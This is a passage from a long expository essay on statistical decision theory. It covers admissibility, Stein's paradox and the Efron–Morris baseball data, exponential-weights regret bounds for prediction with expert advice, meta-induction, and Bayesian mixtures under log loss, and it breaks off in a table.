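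The second part of the theorem is easier to prove. If every hypothesis has positive probability, a rule that did better than the Bayes rule under one hypothesis and no worse under the others would have a lower average risk, which is impossible because the Bayes rule already has the lowest. Without that condition, a Bayes rule can be absurd. Someone who is certain that a coin always lands heads expects no loss from a rule that estimates the probability of heads as 1 if every toss lands heads and as 5 otherwise, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

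The theorem assumes that each hypothesis gives known probabilities for the data, which is a problem if it is supposed to show that people should use probabilities at all. The LessWrong post avoids this assumption by treating measurement errors as part of the world, so that "it is 0 degrees and the thermometer reads 1" becomes a separate possibility. The random choice between rules also uses probabilities, and those are much harder to remove.

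### Infinitely many hypotheses

Most statistical problems allow infinitely many hypotheses, and the post warns that the case for Bayes is weaker there. Let θ be an unknown quantity that could be any number, and let x be a single measurement of it, with an error that follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1. The obvious estimate is x itself, which has a risk of 1 under squared error whatever θ is. A Bayesian whose prior is a normal distribution around 0 with variance k² uses the estimate

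k²/(k² + 1) × x

This is half of x for k = 1 and 99% of x for k = 10. No k gives exactly x, and neither does any other prior. But x is admissible, so the conclusion of the finite theorem does not hold here.

*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews the conditions that restore some form of it. Wald's own versions need the set of hypotheses to be compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges) and the losses and risks to vary continuously. The measurement problem doesn't meet these conditions, but a later theorem covers it. If every data set is possible under every hypothesis, and the loss is strictly convex and grows without bound as the estimate goes off to infinity, then every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules. However, not every limit of Bayes rules is admissible.

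Even in a bounded problem, an admissible rule may not be a Bayes rule if the range of possible values excludes its endpoints. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is positive but can be as small as you like, and we estimate it after one toss. "Always answer 0" is admissible, because every other rule does worse if the chance is small enough. But it isn't a Bayes rule, because the Bayes estimate is the posterior mean, which is positive when the chance must be positive.

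Duanmu and Roy solve this by letting priors use infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Mathematical logic has a rigorous theory of them. A prior that puts all its weight on an infinitesimal chance of heads makes "always answer 0" optimal up to an infinitesimal difference. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, then proved a version without conditions on compactness or continuity. A rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes among ordinary rules for a prior that gives every hypothesis a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight.

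This completely answers Wald's question, but admissibility is such a weak requirement that a rule can meet it and still be poor. For example, the rule that ignores the measurement and always answers 3 is the Bayes rule for someone certain that θ is 3. It is admissible for the same reason as always answering 0.5 for a coin, because no other rule has zero risk when θ is 3. But if θ is 100, the rule's risk is 9,409, compared with 1 for x.

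### Stein's paradox

In the 1950s Charles Stein proved that estimating each mean by its own measurement stops being admissible when there are three or more means to estimate. Suppose there are p unknown means, θ₁ to θₚ, and one measurement of each, x₁ to xₚ, with independent normal errors of variance 1. Each measurement could be the average of many observations. The loss is the total squared error over the p estimates, so this estimate has a risk of p.

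In 1961 Willard James and Stein published a rule with a lower risk whatever the means are:

estimate of θᵢ = (1 − (p − 2)/S) × xᵢ, where S = x₁² + … + xₚ²

The rule shrinks all the measurements toward zero by the same proportion. It shrinks them a lot if they are close to zero overall and hardly at all if they are far away. To find its risk, write m for (p − 2)/S, so that the rule subtracts m × xᵢ from each measurement. The total squared error then has three terms:

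1. The sum of (xᵢ − θᵢ)², which is the error of the plain measurements and averages p.
2. Minus 2m times the sum of xᵢ(xᵢ − θᵢ). Stein showed that for normal errors of variance 1, the average of (xᵢ − θᵢ) × g equals the average rate at which g changes with xᵢ. Taking g = xᵢ/S gives a rate of 1/S − 2xᵢ²/S², and these rates add up to (p − 2)/S. The whole term therefore averages −2(p − 2)² × E[1/S], where E stands for the average.
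3. m² × S, which averages (p − 2)² × E[1/S].

Adding them gives

risk = p − (p − 2)² × E[1/S]

Since S is positive, the risk is below p whenever there are at least three means, whatever their values. With two means, p − 2 is zero and the rule leaves the measurements unchanged. If all the means are zero, E[1/S] is 1/(p − 2), so the risk is 2 however many means there are. With ten means, the plain measurements have a risk of 10.

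| Total risk for ten means | All means 0 | All means 1 | All means 3 | All means 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain measurements | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| James–Stein | 2.0 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| Always answer 3 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 490 |

Of these three rules, only "always answer 3" is admissible. The James–Stein rule dominates the plain measurements, but its multiplier is negative when S is less than p − 2, which flips the sign of every measurement. With ten means that are all zero, this happens 37% of the time. Setting the multiplier to zero in those cases gives a rule that dominates James–Stein, with lower risk whatever the true means are, but this rule is also inadmissible.

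The result is known as Stein's paradox because it holds even when the quantities are unrelated. They could be the weight of a dog, the rainfall in Lima and the length of a bridge, with each measurement rescaled to have the same error variance. It seems absurd that a measurement of the bridge should affect our estimate of the dog's weight.

Part of the explanation is that the guarantee covers only the total risk. Suppose nine of ten means are 0 and the tenth is about 3.2. James–Stein lowers the total risk from 10 to 6.2. The risk for each of the nine falls from 1 to 0.37, but the risk for the tenth rises from 1 to 2.9. Someone who wants to reduce the total error has reason to accept this trade, but someone who cares only about the dog does not.

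The effect isn't limited to the normal distribution. Johnstone, in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, credits the statistician Lawrence Brown with showing quite generally that the natural estimators are inadmissible in three or more dimensions. In a 1971 paper, Brown connected admissibility to whether a randomly moving particle keeps returning to where it started. Simple random motion does return in one or two dimensions, but in three or more it eventually drifts away.

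### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tried the method on batting averages, the share of a player's official turns at bat that end in a hit. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted exactly 45 times early in the 1970 season, because the method needs measurements with equal error variances. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, a likely outlier, who had 18 hits for an average of 0.400. They used these early results to predict each player's average over the rest of the season.

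*Stein's Paradox in Statistics*, their popular account in Scientific American (1977), uses a simple version that shrinks toward the group's average of 0.265 instead of zero. Estimating this center from the data changes p − 2 to p − 3, so the method needs at least four players. Luck alone gives a typical player's average over 45 turns a standard deviation of about 0.066, and the standard deviation of the 18 averages was only about 0.070, so the rule kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average. Clemente's prediction fell from 0.400 to 0.294, and he went on to hit 0.346. Thurman Munson's rose from 0.178 to 0.247, and he hit 0.316.

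In Efron and Morris's comparison, the total squared error was 0.077 for the early averages and 0.022 for the shrunken ones, a reduction by a factor of 3.5. Shrinking gave the better prediction for 16 of the 18 players. In the 1975 paper, Efron and Morris also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, and the error rate of a common statistical test. In all three applications, shrinking reduced the mean squared error to less than half that of the plain averages.

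The theorem is about average error, so one group of 18 players can't confirm it, and its proof doesn't depend on such data. But the data show that the gain can be large in an ordinary problem where the errors are only roughly normal. The method ignores what else is known about each player. Clemente had already won four batting titles, so a baseball fan with a sensible prior would have pulled his average down less.

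### A prior spread too thin

Plain averages have a Bayesian derivation of a sort. If we apply Bayes' rule with a "prior" that is equally high at every real number, the posterior mean is exactly x. But statisticians call this prior improper, because the area under its curve is infinite rather than 1, so it isn't a probability distribution. The proof that a Bayes rule with a positive prior is admissible relies on comparing finite averages, so it doesn't automatically carry over to improper priors.

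A calculation along the lines of one by Duanmu and Roy shows how the number of means matters. It replaces the flat curve with a real prior that is nearly flat, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000. With one mean, the average risk of x under this prior exceeds the lowest possible by about 0.000001. The prior gives an interval of length 1 near zero a probability of about 0.0004. If another estimator were never worse than x and had a risk 0.01 lower throughout that interval, its average risk would be lower than that of x by at least 0.000004. This is more than the possible 0.000001, so no such estimator exists. Because risk curves are continuous here, a wide enough prior rules out any smaller or more local improvement in the same way, so x is admissible.

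With three means, the available advantage is about 0.000003, but a cube with sides of length 1 near zero has a probability of only about 0.00000000006. A rival could therefore do much better than the plain averages inside the cube without its average gain exceeding the available advantage, and James–Stein does. The plain averages are still admissible with two means, but this is a borderline case, and proving it requires a more carefully chosen prior.

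Defenders of Bayes can fairly reply that this is a problem with improper priors. In the discussion of Steinhardt's essay, Yudkowsky cites Jaynes's view that certain paradoxes about infinite sets of hypotheses come from misusing limits. The same explanation applies here, because every nearly flat normal prior gives an admissible rule and admissibility is lost only in the limit.

### Whether the theorem helps anyone choose

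Steinhardt calls the methods that Wald's theorem picks out "local optima," and his main objection applies to them because the theorem doesn't determine which one to use. He would rather have a method that comes close to the best one without being a local optimum than a local optimum that is far from the best. For the ten means, hardly anyone would choose "always answer 3" over James–Stein, even though "always answer 3" is admissible and James–Stein is not.

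One commenter on *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* objected to the term "local optimum" because the theorem doesn't define what it means for methods to be near each other, or give a single scale on which to rank them all. The theorem also implies that if one method were best overall, it would be a Bayes rule too. Steinhardt replied to a similar comment that knowing the best method is Bayesian still leaves infinitely many priors to choose from. The commenter had already conceded that knowing a better Bayesian method exists doesn't tell anyone how to find it.

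Yudkowsky admitted that he understood this theorem the least of those he relied on, but he thought it showed that non-Bayesian rules give "intrinsically wrong answers." He said he would take the criticism seriously if the superior Bayesian rules had only an unfair advantage, like that of the plan "just buy the winning lottery ticket," which beats every sensible plan but which no reasoning could have produced.

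For several means, the better Bayesian rules don't depend on a lucky guess about the means. Suppose the means come from a normal distribution around 0 with variance A. If we know A, the posterior mean multiplies each measurement by 1 − 1/(1 + A). If we don't, we can estimate 1/(1 + A) from the data, because the measurements have variance 1 + A and (p − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + A). Putting that estimate into the formula gives exactly the James–Stein rule. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the data supply part of the prior.

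A fully Bayesian version, called a hierarchical model, also puts a prior on A and updates it along with the means. In 1971 William Strawderman found proper priors of this kind, for five or more means, whose Bayes rules are admissible and never have higher risk than the plain averages. A Bayesian who uses one of these priors can therefore match Stein's guarantee and avoid the defects of the James–Stein formula.

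Minimax, the alternative Steinhardt prefers and praises for giving a complete prescription, doesn't settle the choice here. The plain averages are minimax, with a risk of p everywhere, and so is every rule that dominates them. A statistician who relied only on minimax could therefore keep using the plain averages.

The hierarchical model gives a more convincing reason to shrink when the means have something in common, as batting averages do, than when they are unrelated, as with the dog, the rainfall and the bridge. A Bayesian with separate, fixed priors for those three would update each on its own measurement and see no reason to pool them. Stein's guarantee still holds for unrelated means, because it doesn't require the means to come from a common distribution. But the improvement is tiny if the means are far from the point toward which the rule shrinks, as with the ten means of 10 in the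 table. Gaining much from shrinking requires picking a point near the true means, and for unrelated quantities that takes prior knowledge about each one.

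## Betting on horses with many advisers: guarantees without assumptions about the data

Stein's guarantee holds whatever the means are, but its proof assumes that the measurement errors are independent and normal. Online learning makes no assumptions about how the data arise. Steinhardt considers it the most important idea in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, where he uses it to answer the objection that frequentist methods need a correct model or independent data.

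His example is a bettor who knows nothing about horses but hears advice from n people before each race. Every race follows the same steps:

1. Each adviser recommends a bet.
2. The bettor divides a fixed stake among the recommended bets.
3. The horses run, and the bettor finds out how every recommended bet did, including those they put nothing on.

We can rescale the results so that each adviser's loss in a race lies between 0 and 1. The bettor's loss is then the average of the advisers' losses, weighted by the share of the stake given to each. The advisers may copy each other, change their methods halfway through the season or know nothing about horses. Someone may even fix the races to make the bettor lose. The bettor still wants to end the season with a total loss not much above that of the adviser who turns out to be best.

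Koolen (2011), in *Combining Strategies Efficiently*, gives everyday problems of the same kind, such as a farmer deciding whether to irrigate when it might rain, or a diabetic choosing a dose of insulin. The diabetic's experts could include a physician's recommendation and a statistical model based on the patient's diary. The reading list *Low-Regret Learning* (2012) also calls the field "prediction with expert advice" and "individual-sequence prediction."

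### Following the leader

A bettor who always puts the whole stake on the adviser with the best record so far can do much worse than every adviser. Hutter and Poland (2005) give a simple example in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*. The first of two advisers loses 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, in points per race. The second loses 1/2 in the first race and then 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After the first race, the first adviser leads by half a point, but then loses the second race. The second adviser now leads by half a point, and loses the third. This pattern continues, so from the second race on, the bettor always backs the adviser who is about to lose. After 100 races the bettor has lost at least 99 points, while the advisers have lost 50 and 49.5.

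If a bettor uses any predictable rule to back a single adviser in each race, an opponent who knows the rule can give a loss of 1 to the adviser it selects and 0 to all the others. After T races the bettor has lost T points. The advisers' losses also add up to T, so the best of n advisers has lost at most T/n.

One remedy, which dates to James Hannan in 1957, is to add random noise to each adviser's record before choosing the leader. The opponent then can't tell which adviser the bettor will back. Hutter and Poland study a version of this method. The more common remedy is to spread the stake among the advisers.

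### Exponential weights

The exponential weights algorithm, also called Hedge, gives every adviser a starting weight of 1. After each race it multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the learning rate η sets how much each result changes the weights. The bettor then divides the next stake among the advisers in proportion to their weights.

Suppose there are three advisers, Ada, Ben and Cleo, and η is ln 2 (about 0.69), so that a loss of 1 halves an adviser's weight.

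| Race | Shares for Ada, Ben, Cleo | Their losses | Bettor's loss | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |

The bettor has lost 1.82 in total and Ada, the best adviser, has lost 1, so the regret is 0.82. The bettor would have lost only 1.67 by splitting the stake equally every time, because three races are too few to tell which advisers are good.

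The guarantee covers any number of races. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, then after T races

regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8

The proof follows the total weight of all the advisers. If the bettor loses a lot, most of the stake must have been on advisers who did badly, so the total weight falls quickly. But it can't fall below the weight of the best adviser. In detail:

1. The total weight starts at n. Write L* for the total loss of the best adviser. That adviser's final weight is e^(−ηL*), so the final total is at least this much.
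2. Each race multiplies the total weight by the average of e^(−η × loss) over the advisers, weighted by the bettor's shares.
3. The logarithm of this average is at most −η × (the bettor's loss) + η²/8. To see this, treat the logarithm as a function of η. It starts at 0, and its initial slope is minus the bettor's loss. Its second derivative is the variance of the advisers' losses under some set of shares. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the curvature adds at most η²/2 × 1/4.
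4. Write L for the bettor's total loss. Adding up all T races, the logarithm of the final total weight is at most ln n − ηL + η²T/8. By the first step it is at least −ηL*. Rearranging gives L − L* ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

No step uses the probability of any result. For the three races in the table, the bound is 1.58 + 0.26 = 1.84, which is well above the actual regret of 0.82.

A small η makes the first term of the bound large, because the bettor learns slowly. A large η makes the second term large, because the bettor overreacts to single races. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 (ln n)/T), and this choice gives the lowest bound:

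regret ≤ √((T/2) ln n)

On the alternating sequence, a bettor who uses this η for two advisers and 100 races loses about 52.7 points instead of 99 or more. The regret is about 3.2, below the bound of 5.9. The formula for η requires knowing T in advance, but a bettor who doesn't can guess the number of races and start again with double the guess whenever the season runs longer than the guess. This increases the bound only by a constant factor.

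No other method has a much better guarantee. Suppose each adviser loses 0 or 1 in each race, decided by a separate fair coin toss. Over T races, the expected loss is T/2 for any bettor and for each adviser. Each adviser's loss has a standard deviation of (√T)/2, and when the number of advisers n is large, the luckiest typically finishes about √(2 ln n) standard deviations ahead. The bettor's average regret is therefore about (√T)/2 × √(2 ln n) = √((T/2) ln n), which matches the upper bound. A maximum is never below an average, so some sequence of results must produce at least this much regret. The minimax estimate of a coin's bias relied on the same principle.

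The approximation is accurate when n and T are both large. Orabona and Pal (2015) proved a version for a finite number of races, with up to e^(T/3) advisers, in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning*. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) uses the coin-tossing argument to conclude that Hedge is minimax optimal.

### A billion advisers

The number of advisers, n, enters the bound only through its logarithm. For a billion advisers ln n is 20.7, three times its value for a thousand. The bound on average regret is √((ln n)/(2T)), which falls below a target ε once the number of races, T, exceeds (ln n)/(2ε²). With a billion advisers that takes about 10.4/ε² races, or about 1,040 races for an average regret below 0.1.

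These figures assume losses between 0 and 1. If a bettor can win or lose up to a dollar in each race, losses run from −1 to 1. Doubling the range doubles the regret, so the number of races needed quadruples to 41.4/ε². Steinhardt assumes that costs and payoffs are at most $1 per race and gives the figure 28/ε². This guarantee is valid but loose for losses between 0 and 1. For losses between −1 and 1, no method can achieve it when ε is small, by the coin-tossing argument. In that argument, the luckiest of a billion advisers finishes about 6.1 standard deviations ahead on average, so every method needs about 37/ε² races in the worst case.

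The discrepancy doesn't affect Steinhardt's main point. A bettor who knows nothing about racing can nearly match the best of a billion advisers after a few thousand races, without modeling how their advice is related. A Bayesian could also start from a prior over which adviser is best, but would then have to model how each adviser's bets relate to the results.

Long odds, however, greatly increase the number of races needed. If a one-dollar ticket can win $100, the range is 101 instead of 1, which multiplies that number by about 10,000. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) studies losses that are occasionally huge. Its lower bound uses a case in which the best expert never loses and every other expert loses rarely. One loss is enough to rule an expert out, but an expert with no losses so far may still not be the best, because losses are so rare.

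The bettor also needs to see how every recommended bet did. This is easy at a racetrack, but a doctor who follows one of several recommendations sees only what happened to the patient under that treatment. *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) shows that the best possible regret in such cases is √(TK ln(N/K)), up to a constant factor, for K available actions and N experts. Ignoring constants, a doctor with ten treatments and a billion advisers needs about nine times as many rounds as someone who sees every result to reach the same average regret.

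Regret is also harder to interpret if the bettor's choices affect later races. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) distinguishes an adversary who fixes all the losses beforehand from one who reacts to the learner, and notes that regret has a clearer meaning against the first. Suppose a bettor's large stakes shorten the odds on the horses they back. If the bettor had followed the best adviser all season, the odds would have been different, and so would that adviser's record. Low regret also offers little reassurance when one bad decision does permanent damage.

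### Choosing the pool

As with the alternating coin, low regret is of little use if every adviser is bad. Steinhardt accepts this, and argues that it makes the method's assumption unusually clear. The user assumes that at least one adviser has an average loss of at most E, and the method guarantees an average loss of at most E + ε. He states the Bayesian equivalent as a guarantee that no method will do better on average if the data come from the prior. Steinhardt thinks that the data rarely do, and that it is often hard to work out what a prior implies.

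The commenter JGWeissman objected that the online method moves the assumptions into the choice of experts. Someone who wanted to assume nothing would have to include every possible prediction. With two horses in each race, there are 2^T possible sequences of winners over T races. If each sequence is an expert, the bound on average regret is √((ln 2)/2), or 0.59, for any number of races. That bound is useless, because splitting every stake equally between the two horses has an average loss of 0.5, and so an average regret of at most 0.5.

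Exponential weights also learn nothing from such a pool. Whatever the results so far, half of the experts with any given record predict that the first horse will win the next race, and the other half predict the second. The bettor therefore always splits the stake equally.

Between these extremes, adding advisers to the pool makes the comparison more demanding but weakens the guarantee. For example, a bettor who suspects that different advisers are best at different times of year can add imaginary advisers who follow one real adviser for a while and then switch to another.

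| Pool for 1,000 races | ln n | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ten advisers | 2.3 | 0.03 |
| Ten advisers, with up to 5 switches | 43 | 0.15 |
| Ten advisers, with up to 50 switches | 308 | 0.39 |
| Every sequence of winners | 693 | 0.59 |

Allowing up to five switches gives about 5 × 10¹⁸ imaginary advisers, too many to track one by one. Koolen's thesis covers methods that get the same kind of result with far less computation by reusing work across imaginary advisers whose histories overlap.

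Steinhardt agreed with JGWeissman that progress requires assumptions about structure. He was impressed that the guarantee holds for correlated or even adversarial data, and when none of the experts correctly describes how the results arise. A Bayesian model that does not include the true description has no such guarantee in general.

JGWeissman also described choosing a pool as a cruder version of choosing a prior, since an expert is either in or out. But the algorithm doesn't require equal starting weights. If an adviser starts with a share π of the total weight, the same proof bounds the regret against that adviser by ln(1/π)/η + ηT/8. Hutter and Poland use unequal weights, which also allows infinite pools. These weights look like a prior, and with log loss and η = 1 the algorithm is Bayesian updating, but the guarantee doesn't require anyone to believe in them. Giving the eventual winner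 a share of one in a million instead of one in a thousand raises the first term of the bound from 6.9/η to 13.8/η.

Another reader of the essay thought that matching the best single adviser was too modest a goal. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 78% of the time, but the bettor is guaranteed only about 70%. The bettor could add the majority vote to the pool as a fourth adviser. More generally, Steinhardt replied that a learner can compete with the best weighted combination of up to k advisers after about k(ln n)/ε² rounds, or with the best combination of all n after about n/ε² rounds, which is impractical with a billion advisers.

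The commenter Cyan thought methods without priors could "leave money on the table" when a person has strong knowledge that doesn't fit the method's format. For example, a bettor who knows that one stable has been doping its horses would want to use this without waiting a thousand races. Steinhardt answered that some knowledge is easier to express in a minimax method than in a prior, so Bayesians can miss out in the same way. Cyan seems to be right in the doping example, unless the bettor adds an expert that bets on this knowledge and gives it a large starting weight.

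### Worst cases and random choices

Regret bounds cover the worst possible sequence, but most sequences produce less regret. Steinhardt's figure of 28/ε² falls to 4.5/ε² if the best adviser's results have an average variance of 0.1. Hutter and Poland prove bounds that grow with the square root of the best adviser's total loss instead of the number of rounds, so regret is small when some adviser is very good.

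Some bounds are too loose to be useful. The weighted majority algorithm, an older relative of Hedge, combines experts who give yes-or-no predictions. It halves an expert's weight after each mistake and predicts the answer with more total weight. If the best of n experts makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n). A commenter on *Seq Rerun The Weighted Majority Algorithm* applied this to two experts, one who is right 59% of the time and one who always says the opposite. If the better expert makes 41 mistakes in 100 rounds, the bound is about 101 mistakes. The Hedge bound, with η chosen for 100 rounds, is 41 + 5.9, or about 47 mistakes on average.

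But when the prediction must be yes or no, Hedge can only achieve this by randomizing, because an answer can't be split the way a bettor's stake can. The usual method is to treat the shares as probabilities and follow one expert at random, which gives the same loss on average. Randomizing also improves the bound for the weighted majority algorithm, to an average of 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes. With 1,000 experts, the best of whom makes 100 mistakes, the bound falls from 265 to 152.

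In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky says he thinks this improvement is misleading. The worst case for the original algorithm is a round in which slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong answer, because the algorithm then certainly makes a mistake while the total weight falls by only about a quarter. The randomized version has about a 50% chance of being right in such a round. However, these rounds keep occurring only if the environment is an adversary that can predict the algorithm's answers. The proof assumes that the adversary can predict the deterministic answers but not the random ones. If the adversary had a copy of the random numbers, the better bound would no longer hold.

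Yudkowsky therefore predicted that the deterministic version would do better on real problems, where no adversary anticipates the algorithm's predictions, as long as some experts are better than chance. A commenter ran a few simulations with independent experts, and the randomized version did worse on average. Both versions made far fewer mistakes than their bounds allow. However, majority voting works especially well with independent experts, because their errors tend to cancel out.

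The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed with part of this. If the probabilities of the inputs are known, randomizing never helps, because the average over several strategies can't be better than the best of them. But it can help in the worst case. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits contains exactly 250 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which. Checking the bits in any fixed order requires at least 251 checks for some strings. Checking bits at random finds a one after four tries on average, whatever the string.

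Aaronson explained that theorists assume the worst because they don't know which inputs to expect. Yudkowsky replied that once you know your probability distribution, you should use it, and Aaronson called that "an enormous 'once.'" As with the estimates of a coin's bias, Yudkowsky prefers to judge a method by its average performance under a prior, while Aaronson prefers to judge it by its worst case. Aaronson's standard seems safer against opponents who adapt, such as other traders or a better player at rock-paper-scissors. Yudkowsky himself recommends choosing at random against an opponent who can predict you. For a camera that sorts photographs of forests, Yudkowsky's prediction is more plausible.

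The argument about randomness doesn't affect the bettor, who can split the stake. In that case the guarantee involves no random choices.

### Regret bounds and the problem of induction

David Hume argued in the 18th century that we have no good reason to expect the future to resemble the past. Pointing out that it always has before is circular, because that argument already relies on induction. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used regret bounds to answer Hume. His argument has two steps:

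1. Whatever the world is like, someone who weights the available prediction methods by their past success will in the long run do at least as well as the best of them. This is a theorem, so it doesn't rely on induction.
2. So far, inductive methods have predicted much better than alternatives such as guessing or reading tea leaves. The strategy from the first step therefore favors inductive methods now.

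Schurz calls this strategy meta-induction, because it applies induction to methods instead of events. Like the bettor, someone using it has to divide their trust among several methods, because imitating only the best method so far fails against methods that start doing badly as soon as someone copies them.

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to contradict Schurz. In a version that David Wolpert published in 1996, all learning methods perform equally well on average over all possible worlds. For example, if a coin has landed heads twice, the third toss can be heads or tails, so a method that predicts heads is right in one of the two cases, and so is a method that predicts tails. The same is true after any other beginning, so every method is right half the time on average. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the theorems cover only predictions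 about cases the learner hasn't seen, since any learner can reproduce the cases it has seen.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a learner runs exponential weights for 100 tosses with the experts "always heads" and "always tails." One of the two is right at least half the time, so the learner never loses more than 50 + 5.9 points. If all the tosses land the same way, the learner loses at most 5.9 points instead of 50. Averaged over all sequences, the learner still loses exactly 50, like every other learner, because large gains on the very rare sequences with a strong pattern are offset by small losses on many others. Schurz considers this combination an advantage even in the short run.

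Giving every sequence the same weight amounts to using a peculiar prior, which treats the tosses as those of a fair coin. Among sequences of 1,000 tosses, it gives a total probability below 0.2% to those in which the numbers of heads and tails differ by 100 or more. A Bayesian with this prior would still give heads a probability of one half on the next toss after a thousand heads in a row. Schurz shows that in the infinite case, such a prior gives probability zero to all the worlds in which meta-induction has a lasting advantage.

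A common reply to the theorems, made in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), is that they assume all observations are equally possible at every point, whereas the real world is "massively structured." Schurz objects that this reply is circular too, because we know about the structure only from past observations. He has a point if the aim is to answer Hume, but someone who only wants to predict races can reasonably assume some structure.

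The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg thinks that Schurz's argument comes close to justifying induction, but that it relies on the factual claim that something like a scientific method of prediction exists and has done much better than its rivals. Even then, it justifies sticking with that method only for now, because the weights will change if the method's record gets worse. Sterkenburg also questions the fixed pool, because people keep inventing new methods. Meta-induction would have to be optimal for a growing pool, which is a stronger requirement than the one in Schurz's first step.

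The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related difficulty in 1955. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) summarizes his point as follows: induction can't tell us in which respects the future will resemble the past. Suppose one adviser always backs the favorite. Another backs the favorite until the end of this season and the outsider from then on. Their records are identical today, so any method that uses only past losses treats them equally. If both started with the same weight, the bettor will enter the new season with equal money on each.

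Exponential weights limit the loss from this ignorance but can't eliminate it. The logarithm of a thousand is only 6.9, so the bettor can include a thousand advisers of the second kind, each changing over on a different date, and still learn within a few hundred races which one to follow. But if the pool also contains every adviser who changes over twice, three times or any number of times, it again covers every possible sequence, and the bound goes back to 0.59. The bettor has to leave most of these advisers out, or give them very little weight, before the first race.

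## Forecasting rain: where Bayesian and worst-case methods coincide

Exponential weights becomes Bayesian updating when the experts give probabilities and log loss is the score. Suppose several forecasters each give a probability of rain for the next day every evening, and a learner combines these into a single forecast. A forecast of 80% has a log loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't.

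### One algorithm with two names

With η = 1 and log loss, the factor e^(−loss) in exponential weights is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Multiplying each weight by that probability and rescaling is Bayes' rule. In the lecture slides *Machine Learning Theory 2026*, Koolen (2026) works through the algebra for any finite pool of forecasters.

Suppose Dana always says 80% and Eli always says 40%, and they start with equal weights. The learner's first forecast is 60%. If it rains, the weights change to the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, so Dana's share rises to two thirds and the next forecast to 67%. A Bayesian who thinks that either Dana or Eli is announcing the true probabilities, and initially considers the two equally likely, would give the same forecasts.

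If it rains again, the learner has given the two wet days a probability of 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40. This is also the average of the probabilities that Dana and Eli gave them, 0.64 and 0.16. The same holds over any number of days, which makes the guarantee easy to prove. Write w(i) for the starting weight of expert i, Pᵢ(x) for the probability that expert i gave to the whole record x, and M(x) for the mixture's probability:

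1. M(x) = the sum over all j of w(j) Pⱼ(x) ≥ w(i) Pᵢ(x), because no term is negative.
2. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, the mixture's total loss ≤ expert i's total loss − ln w(i).

The regret to expert i is therefore at most −ln w(i) on every possible record. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the same short proof. The proof uses no assumption about the weather, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of days. With ten equally weighted forecasters, the bound is ln 10, or about 2.3.

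Log loss can also be interpreted in terms of gambling. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, consider gamblers who bet all their capital in every round, divided in proportion to their forecasts. Whatever the odds, the learner's regret is the logarithm of the ratio of the best expert's final capital to the learner's. If the learner gives each expert i a share w(i) of the capital at the start and never moves money between experts, the learner ends with at least w(i) times what expert i would have ended with by betting all of it. Each expert's current share of the total capital is its Bayesian weight.

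The weights of several good experts can also be added together. If experts who each lose at most 50 points hold a millionth of the total weight between them, the mixture loses at most 50 + 13.8 points, however many other experts there are. In *The Universality Lens*, Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) use the regret of a mixture with a nearly uniform prior to explain why neural networks can predict well even with far more adjustable parameters than training examples.

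### A year against the best constant forecast

The pool can also be infinite, with one forecaster for each probability q between 0 and 1, who announces q as the chance of rain every day of the year. The best forecaster in hindsight is the one whose q equals the actual share of rainy days. With a uniform prior over q, the mixture's forecast after r rainy days out of d is (r + 1)/(d + 2), the same formula as the uniform-prior estimate of a coin's bias.

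No single q has positive weight now, so the bound −ln w(i) is useless, but the regret can be calculated directly. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the mixture gives a particular year with r rainy days a probability of 1 / (366 × the number of ways to place r rainy days in 365). From this it follows that

regret = ln 366 + ln(the chance of exactly r rainy days if each day has a chance r/365 of rain)

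A chance can't exceed 1, so the regret is at most ln 366 ≈ 5.9. It reaches this maximum when every day is dry or every day is wet.

These extreme years suggest that a better prior would give more weight to values of q near 0 and 1. Krichevsky and Trofimov proposed a density proportional to 1/√(q(1 − q)), which changes the forecast to (r + ½)/(d + 1). After one dry day, the forecast chance of rain is 25% instead of 33%. With this prior, the regret is at most ½ ln 365 + ln 2, or about 3.6.

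| Rainy days in the year | Loss of best constant forecast | Regret, uniform prior | Regret, Krichevsky–Trofimov prior | Regret, minimax forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
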